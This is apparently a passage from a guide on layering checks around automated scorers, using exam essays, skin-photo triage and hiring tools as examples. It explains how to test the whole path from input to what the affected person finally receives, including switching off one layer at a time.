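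Some situations call for a different order. A person should review inputs first when a delay could do harm, as in an emergency department, or when a single result matters so much that the operator would pay for a human reading anyway. If a format rule often rejects valid inputs from one group, the rejected inputs should go to a person instead of back to the sender. For photographs, the camera should run the quality check, so that a poor image can be retaken while the patient is still there. If one input in ten is out of scope, as in the teledermatology set, it may be cheaper to have a nurse sort the cases first or to train the scorer on the missing conditions.

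Appeal comes last in any order and cannot replace the other layers, because it protects people only if it finishes before anyone acts on the score. In Texas, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), rescored results arrive weeks after the school year ends, and in the meantime some pupils believe they have failed and may have to take a remedial class.

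### Testing the whole path

Each layer can pass its own test while the system as a whole fails. Suppose the board submits 200 out-of-scope essays. The scope check stops 190 of them, and examiners correctly label 171 of those "not scored". Both layers have performed as expected, but the program that sends results to schools accepts only numbers and turns every blank into a zero. The other 29 essays have received marks, so all 200 pupils would get a number with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

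To find such faults, the tester sends an out-of-scope input in at the front, as with planted essays, but follows it beyond the examiner and records what the affected person finally receives. For the exam board, this means creating test candidates at a cooperating school, uploading their essays with everyone else's and waiting for the results. The tester should then answer these questions for each candidate:

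- What does the results page or letter show, and would a parent understand it?
- Does the stated reason match what was wrong with the essay?
- Did the result arrive in time for the candidate to sit the exam again or send the right file?
- If the candidate appeals, does a person read the essay, and how long does that take?
- Does the school's own database contain "not scored", a zero or nothing at all?

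The main figure is the share of test candidates who received the right outcome, with a correct reason and in time to act on it. In the example, none of the 200 did, although the scope check caught 95% and the examiners upheld 90% of those flags. Valid but unusual essays should go through the same process, because a wrongly flagged pupil may get the right mark three weeks after everyone else.

The tester should also switch off one layer at a time, in a copy of the system that holds no real candidates. If the scope check stops responding, the software may hold every essay until the check recovers, or pass them all to the scorer. Developers sometimes choose to let essays through to avoid delays, and testing the scope check alone would not reveal this. With the scope check off, the board can also see how many of its 1,000 out-of-scope essays the remaining layers stop.

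In hiring, the path is longer and the operator sees less of it. A tester could apply for a vacancy with a recording in German, as Schellmann did, and follow the application into the employer's list of candidates, where an application marked "not scored" may end up at the bottom. The tool's maker cannot learn this from its own records, so it needs an employer's help to run the test.
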